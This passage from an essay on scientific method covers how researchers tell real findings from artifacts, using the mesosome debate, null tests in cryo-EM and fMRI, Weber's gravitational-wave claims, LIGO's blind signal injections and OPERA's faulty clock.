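In 2001, Rasmussen made a broader criticism, arguing that microbiologists had not applied any constant method to the mesosome. He held that a similar "methodological flux" runs through all experimental work, so philosophers should not expect to extract general rules from its history. His earlier research is consistent with this view. A summary of his project in Grantome, a database of research grants, describes how each major change in specimen preparation in the early decades of electron microscopy brought surprising images and new ways of interpreting them. In *Picture Control*, his history of the electron microscope in American biology, he argues that scientists settle matters of fact only by agreeing on standard methods of inquiry. Hudson (2003), in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology*, re-examined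 the same research articles and reported finding constant use of reliable process reasoning rather than flux.

### What they disagree about

All three accept that the microscopists of the 1960s were wrong about the mesosome, but they disagree partly about which considerations changed people's minds. This historical question is hard to settle because the same experiments fit both Culp's account and Hudson's. By the early 1980s, microscopists had evidence against the mesosome from several methods that avoided ordinary fixation, and they also had good reasons to trust frozen sections in particular. Scientists do sometimes ask for agreement between methods. Soler and colleagues describe journal reviewers who hold back a paper until its authors have reached the result by a second method. That is evidence of what reviewers want, but it doesn't show what persuaded microbiologists to give up the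 mesosome.

Culp and Hudson also disagree about how much evidence agreement provides. In terms of likelihood ratios, Hudson is concerned with the ratio for each method and Culp with whether the ratios multiply, and both matter. Hudson is right that agreement cannot make up for bad methods, since any number of methods with a ratio of 1 provide no evidence. But he goes too far if he means that agreement adds nothing when each method is mediocre. Four independent methods with a ratio of 3 provide as much evidence as one method with a ratio of 81, enough to raise someone's confidence from 20% to 95%.

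The two views differ less when one asks how scientists know that a process is reliable. In *Producing a Robust Body of Data with a Single Technique*, Gandenberger argues that several independent arguments for one technique can serve the same purpose that several techniques serve for Culp. His example is an apparatus that Joseph Erlanger, Herbert Gasser and George Bishop built in 1921 to record the brief voltages in nerves. Older recorders had moving parts heavy enough to distort fast signals, but the new one used a beam of electrons.

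They calibrated it with steady voltages, which left open whether it could follow rapidly changing ones. However, when they switched on a known voltage, it responded almost instantly, while an older instrument took about six thousandths of a second to respond fully. It also traced alternating currents of known frequency correctly. Physics gave a reason to expect these results, since electrons have negligible mass. An error in one of these arguments would probably not undermine the others. This is reliable process reasoning about a single instrument, but its strength comes from agreement between independent lines of evidence.

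Rasmussen disagrees with both of them more deeply, because he doubts that any general rule explains how the microscopists reached the right answer. The history gives him some support, since Nanninga in 1971 and Higgins and Daneo-Moore in 1974 drew opposite conclusions from similar results. They could not have used a rule about agreement to determine whether a crack through unfixed cells was bypassing mesosomes that were there.

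But the reasoning was less circular than the experimenter's regress suggests. Researchers could see that most of the pictures came from fixed cells without knowing whether mesosomes were real, and Nanninga tested fixation, the shared step, more than a decade before frozen sections helped settle the question. The disagreement in 1974 was about a particular mechanism, the path of the crack, which frozen sections did not depend on.

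### Listing what two methods share

Before treating agreement as evidence, an investigator can write down everything the two methods have in common. The list should include the steps, from collecting the specimen to analysing the data; the materials, such as a batch of cells, a chemical or a piece of software; the assumptions needed to interpret the results; and the people who made the choices and judgments. For each item, the investigator asks whether a single fault there could produce both results. Some comparisons from the platelet and mesosome studies look like this:

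| Methods that agree | What they share | A fault that could produce both results |
|---|---|---|
| Electron and fluorescence pictures of one platelet slice | The slice and its mounting | Debris that blocks electrons and takes up the stain |
| Resin sections after osmium tetroxide and after glutaraldehyde | Chemical fixation, drying, resin and stains | The membrane folds during fixation or drying |
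| Resin sections and freeze-fractures of fixed cells | The fixative | The membrane folds during fixation |
| Freeze-fractures and frozen sections of unfixed cells, with few or no mesosomes | Freezing | Freezing destroys real mesosomes |

Methods with different names can share a step. Higgins and Daneo-Moore used two fixatives, but these were not fully separate chemical treatments, because both groups of cells spent a night in osmium tetroxide before sectioning.

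Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence when the same person reads both results, because someone who has seen the first may look for it in the second. With platelets, one person could mark the dots on the electron micrographs, and another could mark them on the fluorescence pictures without seeing the first set. Bias toward agreement was less of a worry than usual with Skaer, because he expected the pictures to disagree.

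The next step is to roughly estimate the probability of the most plausible shared fault. If fixation has a one-in-five chance of folding the membrane in every fixed specimen, then pictures of fixed specimens cannot give a likelihood ratio above 5, however many laboratories contribute them. The most useful new method would avoid fixation, even if it is harder or gives uglier pictures. If no such method exists, the investigator can at least change how the specimens are fixed while keeping everything else the same.

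The list contains only faults that somebody has thought of, so an empty list does not reduce $s$ to zero. Wade looked for the assumptions behind the group-selection models after his results with beetles had contradicted those models, although the assumptions had been in the published versions all along. It therefore makes sense to have the list written by someone who, like Skaer, expects the finding to be an artifact.

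## Running the analysis on data that contain no signal

In a null test, Salvioni switched off his lamp and still saw the N-ray maxima, which showed that his procedure could produce them on its own. A null test can reveal faults that nobody thought to put on a list of shared steps and assumptions, because the investigator doesn't need to guess beforehand what is wrong.

An analysis can produce a false pattern by selecting or adjusting data to resemble a template, or by making so many comparisons that some appear significant by chance. Tests on data with no signal have exposed the first problem in electron microscopy and the second in brain imaging.

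### Einstein from noise

In cryo-electron microscopy, biologists photograph many frozen copies of a molecule to work out its three-dimensional structure. A single copy is barely visible through the noise, so software turns and shifts the pictures until they line up, then averages them. This should cancel the noise and leave the molecule. To line the pictures up, the software often compares each one with a template, an image of what the biologists expect to see.

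*Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the microscopist Helen Saibil, reproduces a demonstration that Shatsky and colleagues published in 2009. They produced a picture of Albert Einstein from 1,000 images of pure noise by using a photograph of him as the template. Every noise image resembles the photograph slightly more in some positions than in others, and the software chose the best position each time.

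A smaller case shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the template is a pattern of 100 pixels, and there are 10,000 images in which every pixel is random. The only adjustment the software can make is to swap light and dark in an image, which reverses its sign. Write the template as a vector $\mathbf{t}$ of length 1 and each image as a vector $\mathbf{n}_i$ of independent bell-curve values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The match between them is

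$$a_i = \mathbf{n}_i \cdot \mathbf{t}$$

which is positive as often as negative and averages zero. If the software reverses every image with a negative match, the average match becomes the mean of $|a_i|$, which is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. In the other 99 independent directions the noise still cancels, leaving a residue of length $\sqrt{99/10{,}000} \approx 0.10$. The correlation between the averaged image and the template is therefore about

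$$\frac{0.80}{\sqrt{0.80^2 + 0.10^2}} \approx 0.99$$

A single reversed image correlates with the template at only about 0.08, so nobody would notice the resemblance by looking through the images. An average of 100 such images correlates at about 0.63, so collecting more data makes the false picture clearer.

Selecting images can produce a resemblance to the template with fewer images than changing their signs does. If the software changes no signs but averages only the 100 images out of 10,000 that best match the template, the average correlates with the template at about 0.94.

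Real software tries many shifts, not just two signs. Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024) analysed that case in *Einstein from Noise* by treating an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase (its position). The phases largely determine where edges and contours fall. They proved that when software shifts images of bell-curve noise to match a template and then averages them, the average's phases converge on the template's, with a mean squared error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of images. The strengths need not converge, so the result looks like Einstein without being an exact copy. With other kinds of noise, the phases may not converge either, but the average still correlates positively with the template.

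The bias also remains when the images contain a signal. In the mathematical model that Yin and Ling (2026) study in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, a weak signal changes the expected average only in proportion to the square of its strength, at least for some templates. The sign-reversal example behaves the same way. If every image contained a faint copy of the template that added 0.2 to its match, the average match would rise from 0.798 to 0.814, or 2%. The two averages would look the same, so a clear picture would be almost no evidence that the template was in the images.

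### The HIV envelope dispute

In 2013 Mao and colleagues published a structure of the protein complex that HIV uses to attach to human cells. The complex is small by the standards of cryo-electron microscopy, so its images have little contrast. Richard Henderson warned in *Avoiding the pitfalls of single particle cryo-electron microscopy* (2013) that experimenters in this position can honestly believe they have recorded images of their molecule when they have mostly recorded noise.

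Another critic tested the step in which software finds the molecules in the raw pictures. He used 50 views of an earlier map from Mao's group as templates and had the software pick 670,000 "particles" from 25,000 images of random noise. He did no further alignment to the templates, yet the particles yielded a three-dimensional map that matched the original down to details of about 13 ångströms (1.3 nanometres). The original map's resolution was 11 ångströms.

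Mao and colleagues defended their work in the same journal. According to Balanov and colleagues, the main question was whether the data contained any biological information. The noise experiment could not answer this, because it showed only that Mao's group could have obtained such a map from empty images. That meant the map's resemblance to the template was no longer a reason to believe the map. Outside evidence came in late October, when three papers described the complex. Grant reported in *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work* that they conflicted with the earlier structure and that some scientists wanted the earlier paper retracted.

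One safeguard is to leave a band of frequencies out of the alignment and check whether structure appears there anyway. Aligned noise reproduces only the frequencies that the software used to align it (Heymann, 2015). In the 100-pixel example, this would mean choosing each image's sign from 50 of the pixels, then averaging the images and looking only at the other 50. If the images are noise, those 50 pixels will show no structure.

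*High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* (Chen, McMullan and colleagues, 2013) proposed replacing the fine detail in the real images with noise and processing them again. Any fine structure in the new map must come from the processing.

These checks have to cover particle picking as well as alignment. *Structure from Noise* (2025) shows that template-based picking can produce false structure from pure noise before alignment begins, so starting the alignment from a new reference is not enough. *Robustness of signal detection in cryo-electron microscopy via a bi-objective-function approach* describes noise particles that were picked with an HIV template and then aligned from several starting images, including the particles' own average. The picked particles are already biased towards the template, so their average can reproduce it.

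### The dead salmon

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small boxes called voxels and records changes in blood oxygen in each one. An analysis typically tests each voxel separately to see whether its signal changes with the task.

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues followed this procedure closely by scanning a dead salmon. They showed the fish 48 photographs in 12 blocks, with a rest after each block, and recorded 140 images in just under six minutes. They counted a voxel as active if its result had a probability below 0.001 under chance, and ignored groups of fewer than three adjacent voxels. They found an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column. When they corrected for the number of comparisons, no active voxels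 remained, even after they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

About 60,000 voxels in a human scan lie in the brain, so about 60 of them would pass a threshold of 0.001 by chance. Requiring several adjacent voxels to pass would remove most of these if voxels varied independently, but neighbouring voxels share noise and standard processing blurs them together, so false positives tend to come in clumps. Bennett and colleagues cite simulations in which random noise almost always produced clusters that met a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum of 10 voxels.

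Many researchers relied on rules like these. Bennett and colleagues found that 26% of the relevant articles in *NeuroImage* in 2008 reported results without correcting for multiple comparisons, as did 33 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session.

However, a single scan cannot show how often an analysis goes wrong. It also cannot show that multiple comparisons were the only problem with this analysis, because Bennett and colleagues did not account for the similarity between successive images.

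### Three million analyses of people at rest

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, measured the error rate directly. They took scans of 499 healthy people who had been resting in the scanner and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task. One invented schedule alternated 30 seconds of activity with 30 seconds of rest. They drew random samples, usually of 20 or 40 people, and tested whether the whole sample responded to the imaginary task or whether two groups within it responded differently. The correct answer was always no, so an analysis with the advertised error rate of 5% should have produced a false positive in about 50 of every 1,000 draws.

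Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson ran about 3 million group analyses of resting-state fMRI data with the three most common software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. When the software tested voxels separately and corrected for their number, it produced false positives in 5% of analyses or fewer.

Tests of whole clusters did much worse. These tests mark every voxel that passes an initial threshold, then keep a group of adjacent marked voxels only if it is larger than noise would usually produce. With an initial threshold of 0.01, the software found at least one false cluster in up to 70% of analyses. The study's 2015 version, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, reported error rates of 50 to 90% with most of the software for a popular rule of thumb that combined a threshold of 0.001 with a minimum cluster size of 10 voxels.

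In a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16 if the false-alarm rate is 5%, 2.7 if it is 30%, and 1.1 if it is 70%.

The errors came from an incorrect model of noise. The software calculated how large a noise cluster can grow as if the similarity between voxels fell with distance along a bell-shaped curve and the data were equally smooth throughout the brain. In the real scans, distant voxels were more alike than this curve predicts, so noise produced larger clusters than the software calculated. A lenient initial threshold made this worse because it let clusters spread further.

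Eklund and colleagues also tried a permutation test, which needs neither assumption. For two groups of 10, the test randomly reassigns the 20 people to groups, repeats the comparison and records the largest cluster. After many reassignments, it counts an original cluster as significant only if it is larger than 95% of those recorded. Each person's scan stays intact, so the noise keeps its natural shape. In comparisons of two groups, this test had an error rate close to 5%.

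### Corrections and replies

The 2016 paper originally said that its results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the entire literature, and the press repeated the number. Nichols soon wrote that he regretted it. In NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), he estimated how many papers had used cluster tests with the most problematic threshold:

$$40{,}000 \times 0.80 \times 0.59 \times 0.79 \times 0.24 \approx 3{,}600$$

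The four fractions are the shares of papers that contained original data, that corrected for multiple comparisons, that used cluster tests, and that set the initial threshold at 0.01 or looser. About 13,000 other papers had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The journal first declined to print a correction but later changed the sentence to refer to "a number of fMRI studies" and to weakly significant results.

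In *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, Brown and Behrmann wrote that the original claim might have damaged cognitive neuroscience. In a letter printed with theirs, Robert Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, called Eklund and colleagues' conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist". They noted that most of the cluster tests had error rates of 20 to 40% with the 0.01 threshold and 5 to 15% with 0.001, well below the 70% that Eklund and colleagues had emphasised. They also found that a much-publicised 15-year-old bug in AFNI had typically added no more than about five percentage points to the error rates.

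Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, defended the methods used in SPM, arguing that cluster tests fail only with a low initial threshold and that statisticians already knew this. Their defence is too generous, since an error rate of 15% with the stricter threshold is still three times the advertised rate. But the stricter threshold makes a large difference. In another letter, Kessler and colleagues reanalysed real task data with a permutation method and found that nearly all clusters from the 0.001 threshold remained significant. With the 0.01 threshold, only clusters with a corrected probability below 0.00001 did so consistently.

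### Choosing what to randomise

A null test should break the claimed link and preserve everything else that could produce a similar result. To test whether two groups' scans differ, for example, an investigator can shuffle the group labels but should leave each scan unchanged.

A null that destroys too much makes ordinary data look remarkable. Suppose someone tests whether a voxel's signal was higher in the first half of a long scan than in the second. Nothing happened, but each reading correlates at 0.5 with the one before it, and the correlation halves with every further step. This makes the variance of a long average about three times what it would be for independent readings:

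$$\frac{1 + 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 3$$

Shuffling the individual readings removes the correlation between them, so results from the shuffled data have only a third of the variance of results from real scans. A threshold that passes 5% of the shuffled data will pass about 26% of real scans in which nothing happened. A longer scan would not help, because the ratio of the variances stays the same.

Real scans have the same problem. *Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging* reports Eklund's 2012 tests of SPM on scans of nearly 1,500 people at rest, with each person analysed separately. With one of the schedules and light smoothing, SPM found false activity in 18% of people when images were taken every three seconds, 44% at every two seconds and 72% at every second. Images taken closer together are more alike, and the paper's remedy is to shuffle blocks of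 consecutive images, which keeps most of that similarity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar problem with neural networks, in which a tool's results are far better than chance but no better than those it obtains from a network with random weights.

Data chosen as null can still contain a signal. Even the permutation test had error rates of up to 40% when Eklund and colleagues tested single groups. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) traced this to physiological artifacts, which were worst in the scans from Oulu in Finland. In several people, the signal near a large vein at the top of the head happened to follow the invented task schedules. Testing one group leaves in artifacts that would cancel out if two groups sharing them were compared. After Eklund and colleagues trained a program on the Oulu scans to remove artifacts, the error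 rate fell to about 5%.

Critics also objected that the original study used the same invented schedule for everyone, which might have coincided with something people really do in a scanner. Eklund and colleagues therefore gave each person a different random schedule, and the software's error rates did not improve.

Null data should also vary in the ways real data do. FLAME1, an FSL option, produced very few false positives on resting scans, but *Reply to Chen et al* notes that its error rate matched that of FSL's simpler method when both groups had done the same real task. FLAME1's calculations depend on differences in how strongly people respond to the task, and people at rest have no such response.

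The null data must also go through the same processing as the real data. *On the validity of fMRI mega-analyses using data processed with different pipelines* compared groups that should not have differed, but processed one with SPM and the other with FSL. False differences appeared in 10 to 32% of comparisons in one direction and 56 to 95% in the other. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out that even one setting, the resolution to which the software resamples the scans, can strongly affect the results of cluster tests. Eklund and colleagues had left that setting at its default.

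Finally, the investigator needs enough null runs to estimate the false-positive rate. If 20 runs produce no false positives, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, because a procedure with that rate would produce none in 20 runs about 5% of the time. With 1,000 runs, a procedure with a true rate of 5% will usually show a rate between 3.65% and 6.35%. A low rate doesn't show that the procedure can detect a real signal, since a procedure that never reports anything would pass every null test.

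## Calibrating a disputed instrument with planted signals

Null tests cannot show that an instrument would detect a real signal, so investigators also plant known signals. To do this, they need some idea of what the real signal is like, which is hard to know if nobody is sure it has ever been detected. Physicists faced this problem in the 1970s when judging Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves.

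### The experimenter's regress

Harry Collins based the idea of the experimenter's regress on fieldwork he began among gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and Rasmussen later saw the same regress in the mesosome dispute. The physicists could judge a detector only by whether it gave the right answer, and the right answer depended on whether detectable waves reach the Earth. The problem rarely comes up with familiar phenomena. Someone who copies a working laser, for example, can check whether the copy produces a beam.

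Collins (2018) argues in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that running an experiment well takes know-how that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable sign that someone has done it properly is the result. When the result itself is disputed, people can also argue forever about whose experiments were good. Blondlot took advantage of this when he said that anyone who failed to see N-rays needed practice.

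Collins argued that scientists escape the regress by reaching an agreement that evidence alone does not determine. In *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten lists some reasons physicists gave Collins for trusting or distrusting a group, including its nationality, the prestige of its university and whether it worked in industry. Collins inferred that no set of scientific criteria could settle the matter. Feiten objects that this doesn't follow, since people who use unscientific criteria may also have scientific ones.

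### Weber's bars

General relativity predicts that violent events, such as the merger of two black holes, send out waves that very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Weber, at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with large aluminium cylinders. Physics Today (1969) pictured him with one 96 cm in diameter and 153 cm long. A passing wave should make such a cylinder ring at about 1,660 cycles per second, and crystals attached to it turned the vibrations into a voltage.

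Heat also keeps a cylinder vibrating, so a sudden change in one cylinder means little. Weber therefore ran another at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, about 1,000 km away, and looked for simultaneous changes in both. In 1969 he reported 17 of these coincidences over 81 days.

Some coincidences happen by chance, and Weber had a good way of estimating how many. Weber, Lee and colleagues (1973), in *New Gravitational Radiation Experiments*, divided each record into intervals of 0.1 seconds and had a computer list the times when the signal crossed a threshold, which happened about 4,000 times a day. A day has 864,000 such intervals, so two unrelated detectors should cross together about

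$$\frac{4000^2}{864{,}000} \approx 18.5$$

times a day, or 385 times in the 20.8 days of data. Weber's group measured this number by delaying one record relative to the other, which pulls apart any real coincidences, and got an average of 392. With no delay they counted 139 more. They put the excess at over five standard deviations, which chance alone would produce less than once in a million tries.

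According to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, Weber's rate was about 1,000 times higher than physicists expected from general relativity, but his results were credible enough for other groups to try to repeat them. Six experiments found nothing. Physics Today's *No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments* (1973) reported that Richard Garwin and James Levine of IBM had seen no signals in 18 days, and J. Anthony Tyson of Bell Labs none in three months. Weber replied that IBM's cylinder had only a tenth the mass of his smallest working detectors. He found fault with all six experiments, and some of his critics found fault with five, so counting the experiments on each side would have settled little.

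### Errors in Weber's analysis

David Douglass of the University of Rochester found a mistake in Weber's computer program, which read the data in blocks of 1,000 intervals. If one detector crossed the threshold in the first or last interval of a block, the program matched that crossing with the other detector's next one, even if it came later. At 4,000 crossings a day, about eight would fall in those two intervals, close to the seven coincidences a day Weber claimed. In a December 1974 letter, printed with Weber's reply in Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, Garwin reported that this mistake had created nearly all the excess coincidences in a four-day tape Douglass checked.

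Weber's group corrected the program within a week. Weber said that the corrected rate for the tape was still eight a day and that two of the laboratories checking it had made larger errors of their own. His group had also come close to finding the mistake. In their 1973 paper, they considered whether the tape recorders might produce false signals at the beginning or end of a data block, but they looked for such signals and found none.

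A clock error did more damage. Weber's group had compared one of their detectors with Douglass's in Rochester and found an excess of 2.6 standard deviations at a delay of 1.2 seconds. The delay seemed right because the Rochester clock had a deliberate offset of one second and an error of about 0.15 seconds. But one laboratory used Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time, so the excess was between recordings made four hours and 1.2 seconds apart.

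A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light and would get from Maryland to Rochester in less than two thousandths of a second, so no wave could have caused this excess. Weber's group had accidentally run a null test, and it was blind because they thought a signal could be present. The test disproved the Rochester result and is also strong evidence against the method. Chance produces an excess that large at a given delay about once in 200 tries, so either the group was unlucky or their analysis produced false excesses more often than they thought.

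Weber replied that he had never published the Rochester result as a positive claim and that the corrected data showed an even larger excess at zero delay. This hardly helped his case, because his group had now found an excess whether or not the recordings could share a signal.

Garwin suggested that selection could produce such results. He said Weber had told a conference that when the group failed to find an excess, "we try harder", although Weber said Garwin had misreported him. To show the effect of selection, Levine split two streams of random numbers into 40 segments. He tried three thresholds for each stream, making nine combinations, and for each segment kept the combination with the most coincidences above chance. In total he got 258 more coincidences than the 1,811 expected, an excess of about six standard deviations. Choosing the best combination added only about one standard deviation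 per segment, but always in the same direction, while random errors partly cancelled. Over 40 segments, the bias therefore grew relative to the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$.

Levine showed that selection could have created Weber's excess, but not that it did. In 1976 Weber's group published an excess of about two to four standard deviations that persisted over a wide range of thresholds, which is some evidence in their favour. A better defence is to choose the settings using half of the data and apply them unchanged to the other half. *Selectivity and the Production of Experimental Results* (Franklin, 1998) describes a group that did this while investigating claims of new particles in collisions between heavy atoms. The settings that produced a peak in one half produced none in the other.

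### Franklin's reply

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin argues against Collins that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) sets out the strategies he has in mind. Experimenters can check that an apparatus reproduces a known phenomenon, such as the spectrum of hydrogen, or an expected artifact, such as the solvent's spectrum when they measure the infrared spectrum of a dissolved sample. They can also eliminate other explanations, or show that no plausible malfunction would produce the result. Galileo's telescope might have created spots of light near Jupiter, but it is unlikely to have created spots that underwent eclipses as moons do.

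Franklin's other strategies are to rely on a well-tested theory of the apparatus or the phenomenon, and to use statistics. He adds them to Hacking's methods of interfering with the specimen and looking for independent confirmation. He doesn't think any combination of these strategies guarantees a correct result.

Weber's critics exchanged data and programs and checked each other's results. They also applied artificial pulses of known energy to their cylinders and found them in the output, which makes a failure to detect waves much more informative. Suppose seven pulses a day reach the Earth and a detector finds just 5% of planted pulses of the same kind. In 18 days it should find about 6.3 real ones, and the chance of finding none is $e^{-6.3}$, or about 0.2%. Finding nothing would be about 500 times more likely if there were no waves than if seven pulses arrived each day.

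The planted pulses also helped compare two ways of analysing the data. Weber's critics used a linear algorithm, which responds to changes in the vibration's strength or phase. Weber preferred a nonlinear algorithm that responds only to changes in strength. He admitted that the linear one was better at finding short pulses, but argued that real waves must produce longer ones, because his own algorithm found more of them. The critics then ran his algorithm on their data and also searched for longer pulses, but still found nothing.

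Levine planted simulated pulses in a computer model of Weber's apparatus to see what a real wave would look like. Weber's electronics passed a band only 1.6 cycles per second wide, which spreads out a sudden pulse over several tenths of a second. The simulated coincidences therefore covered several neighbouring delays, whereas Weber's excess fell within a single 0.1-second interval. Weber objected that Garwin, who reported the simulation, had never studied his programs.

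Franklin also says that Weber could not detect calibration pulses, which is hard to reconcile with the 1973 paper. Weber and colleagues estimated that both of their detectors would catch 20% of pulses with about the average thermal energy of the vibrating cylinder, 5% of those with a tenth of that energy and 1% of those with a sixtieth. These figures raise a different problem for Weber, because if he was catching 1% of the pulses, his seven coincidences a day implied about 700 pulses a day. Fewer pulses would be needed if they were stronger, but other detectors should then have found them more easily.

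### Whether a planted pulse resembles a wave

Collins answers that calibration assumes a "near identity of effect" between the planted signal and the unknown one. The artificial pulses came from an electric force near one end of the cylinder, whereas a gravitational wave would act on all of it. Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer if he had refused this kind of calibration. He also denies ever arguing that Weber's critics were irrational. He thinks calibration can end a dispute only once people agree to treat the planted signal as a substitute for the real one.

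His objection limits what calibration can show but doesn't make it worthless. Let $q$ be the probability that real waves, if they exist, act so differently from the planted pulses that the detector would miss them all. If the waves are real, the probability of finding nothing is at least $q$, so finding nothing can favour their absence by a factor of at most $1/q$. Someone who puts $q$ at 20% can get a factor of at most 5, however reliably the detector finds planted pulses. Investigators have to test the suspected difference to get stronger evidence.

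Weber had suggested that energy stored in the metal might amplify a real wave. To test this, Ronald Drever's group spent two months planting pulses too weak to detect, and none became detectable. They also planted series of five equal pulses, reasoning that the first ones might use up the stored energy, but saw no significant change in height from one pulse to the next.

Joel Sinsky and Weber had even used gravity alone to disturb a detector, by vibrating a smaller cylinder nearby. Collins notes that Weber could have rejected this too, because a nearby object's gravitational pull differs from a wave that has travelled from a distant source.

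Peter Kafka and Lise Schnupp relied less on planted pulses. They made their experiment as similar to Weber's as possible and analysed the data with both an approximation of his algorithm and the linear one. Whatever was affecting Weber's cylinders should also have affected theirs, even if it was nothing like an electric pulse, but they found no sign of it. Someone could still say that the source had stopped or that the copy differed in some important way, but by then defending Weber meant arguing for a wave that only his detector had picked up.

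Franklin accepts that this was an unusual case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he says that the planted signal is clearly adequate in most physics experiments, and that physicists work hard to establish its adequacy when it is questionable.

### LIGO's secret signal

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) looks for gravitational waves by using lasers to measure tiny changes in the length of its detectors' 4 km arms. It has one detector in Washington State and another in Louisiana. For the observing run of 2009–2010, LIGO and its European partner Virgo agreed that a few members could secretly add signals to the data. These members could add none, one or several, and they sealed a record of their choice in an envelope.

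On 16 September 2010, the detectors recorded a strong signal that rose in frequency, as waves from two merging objects should. According to LIGO, the analysts calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They alerted astronomers, wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. On 14 March 2011, someone opened the envelope in front of about 300 colleagues, and the analysts learned that the signal had been planted.

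The secrecy worked against bias in both directions. Slides from LIGO (2017) described the choice as one between a Nobel Prize and a good night's sleep. People who hoped for a discovery and people who assumed the signal was planted both had to consider that they might be wrong.

The people who made the planted signal had used old software, which gave it an outdated model of the wave and the wrong sign in one detector. As a result, the analysts mistook a neutron star and a black hole for two black holes, and thought the signal came from the wrong part of the sky. But they did find it, so their search evidently did not need an exact match, which is some reassurance about Collins's objection.

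A single success is weak evidence of how often a search works, and other results were less impressive. According to slides from ICRR (2011), a search for general bursts found that noise would produce a signal like the same planted one every 3.27 years, but the search required at least eight years. Scientific American reports that LIGO had spent 18 months on an earlier exercise and then discarded the planted event. To measure a detection rate, LIGO also needed the many simulated signals it added openly.

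### Ten million time shifts

LIGO's improved detectors recorded a real signal on 14 September 2015, from two merging black holes. To find out how often noise could imitate it, the analysts delayed one detector's record relative to the other's, as Weber had done. A wave takes at most about a hundredth of a second to travel between the two detectors, so a longer delay, such as the four hours Weber in effect introduced by mistake, leaves only accidental coincidences.

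*GW150914* (2016) explains how the analysts shifted 16 days of data in about ten million different ways, which gave them the equivalent of 608,000 years of noise. None of it contained anything as strong as the signal. Because they had divided the search into three categories, each of which could produce a false alarm, they multiplied the resulting limit by three:

$$3 \times \frac{16\ \text{days}}{608{,}000\ \text{years}} \approx 2 \times 10^{-7}$$

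*Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (2016) gives the detection's significance as 5.1 standard deviations. With three times as much data, *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) lowered the upper limit on the false alarm rate to one in 1.7 million years.

The 608,000 years came from only 16 days of recordings, so they could not include a fault that did not occur in those days. The analysts checked whether neighbouring shifts behaved like independent samples. If they did, the differences between their counts would have a variance of 2, and the measured value was 1.996. Time shifts also can't reveal a disturbance that reaches both detectors together, because the delay separates its two signals just as it would separate those of a wave. Analysts have to look for such disturbances by other means.

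Collins decided within days that the 2015 signal was "the real thing", though as a sociologist he prefers to ask why nobody in the mainstream doubts it. He expects physicists to judge later experiments by whether they find gravitational waves, just as they already judge experiments on familiar phenomena by whether they find the expected result. The regress is a problem for new and disputed phenomena, and gravitational waves are no longer new or disputed.

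### OPERA's fast neutrinos

Time shifts measure how often noise produces a coincidence, but they would not reveal a clock that is always wrong by the same amount. OPERA, a particle detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, had a fault of this kind. In September 2011 its physicists reported that neutrinos from CERN, about 730 km away, arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. The result had a significance of about six standard deviations, higher than the 5.1 for LIGO's first detection.

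The cause was a badly connected optical fibre that carried the time signal to OPERA's master clock. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) describes how the bad connection reduced the light reaching the receiver, which made the receiver's electrical signal rise more slowly. The signal took longer to reach the level that set the clock, so the clock ran slightly late and the neutrinos seemed to arrive early. As with the thermometer that misreads the melting point of lead, more data would have reduced the random error but not the 60-nanosecond discrepancy.

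The physicists found the fault when they checked the timing system in December 2011. They dated it using muons, particles from cosmic rays that sometimes pass through both OPERA and LVD, another detector in the same laboratory. The muons served as a natural test signal. The time difference between the two detectors had jumped in August 2008, so even a perfect calibration the month before would have missed the fault. The difference then stayed stable until it returned to its earlier value in December 2011, when someone reconnected the fibre properly. The fault therefore affected all the data behind the claim.

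The team improved the timing system and repeated the measurement with a dedicated beam in May 2012. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) gives the new difference between the neutrinos' travel time and light's as 0.6 nanoseconds, with a random uncertainty of 0.4 and an estimated uncertainty of 3.0 from the equipment and method.

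## Real phenomena dismissed as artifacts

OPERA's physicists found the loose fibre, measured the delay it caused and showed that the delay affected all of their data. People who call a finding an artifact often have much less evidence, and some of them are wrong. For half a century, biologists argued over whether the Golgi apparatus, now an accepted part of the cell, was a deposit of metal. More recently, astronomers had good reason to suspect that the first known fast radio burst came from near the telescope rather than from a distant galaxy.

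### The Golgi apparatus

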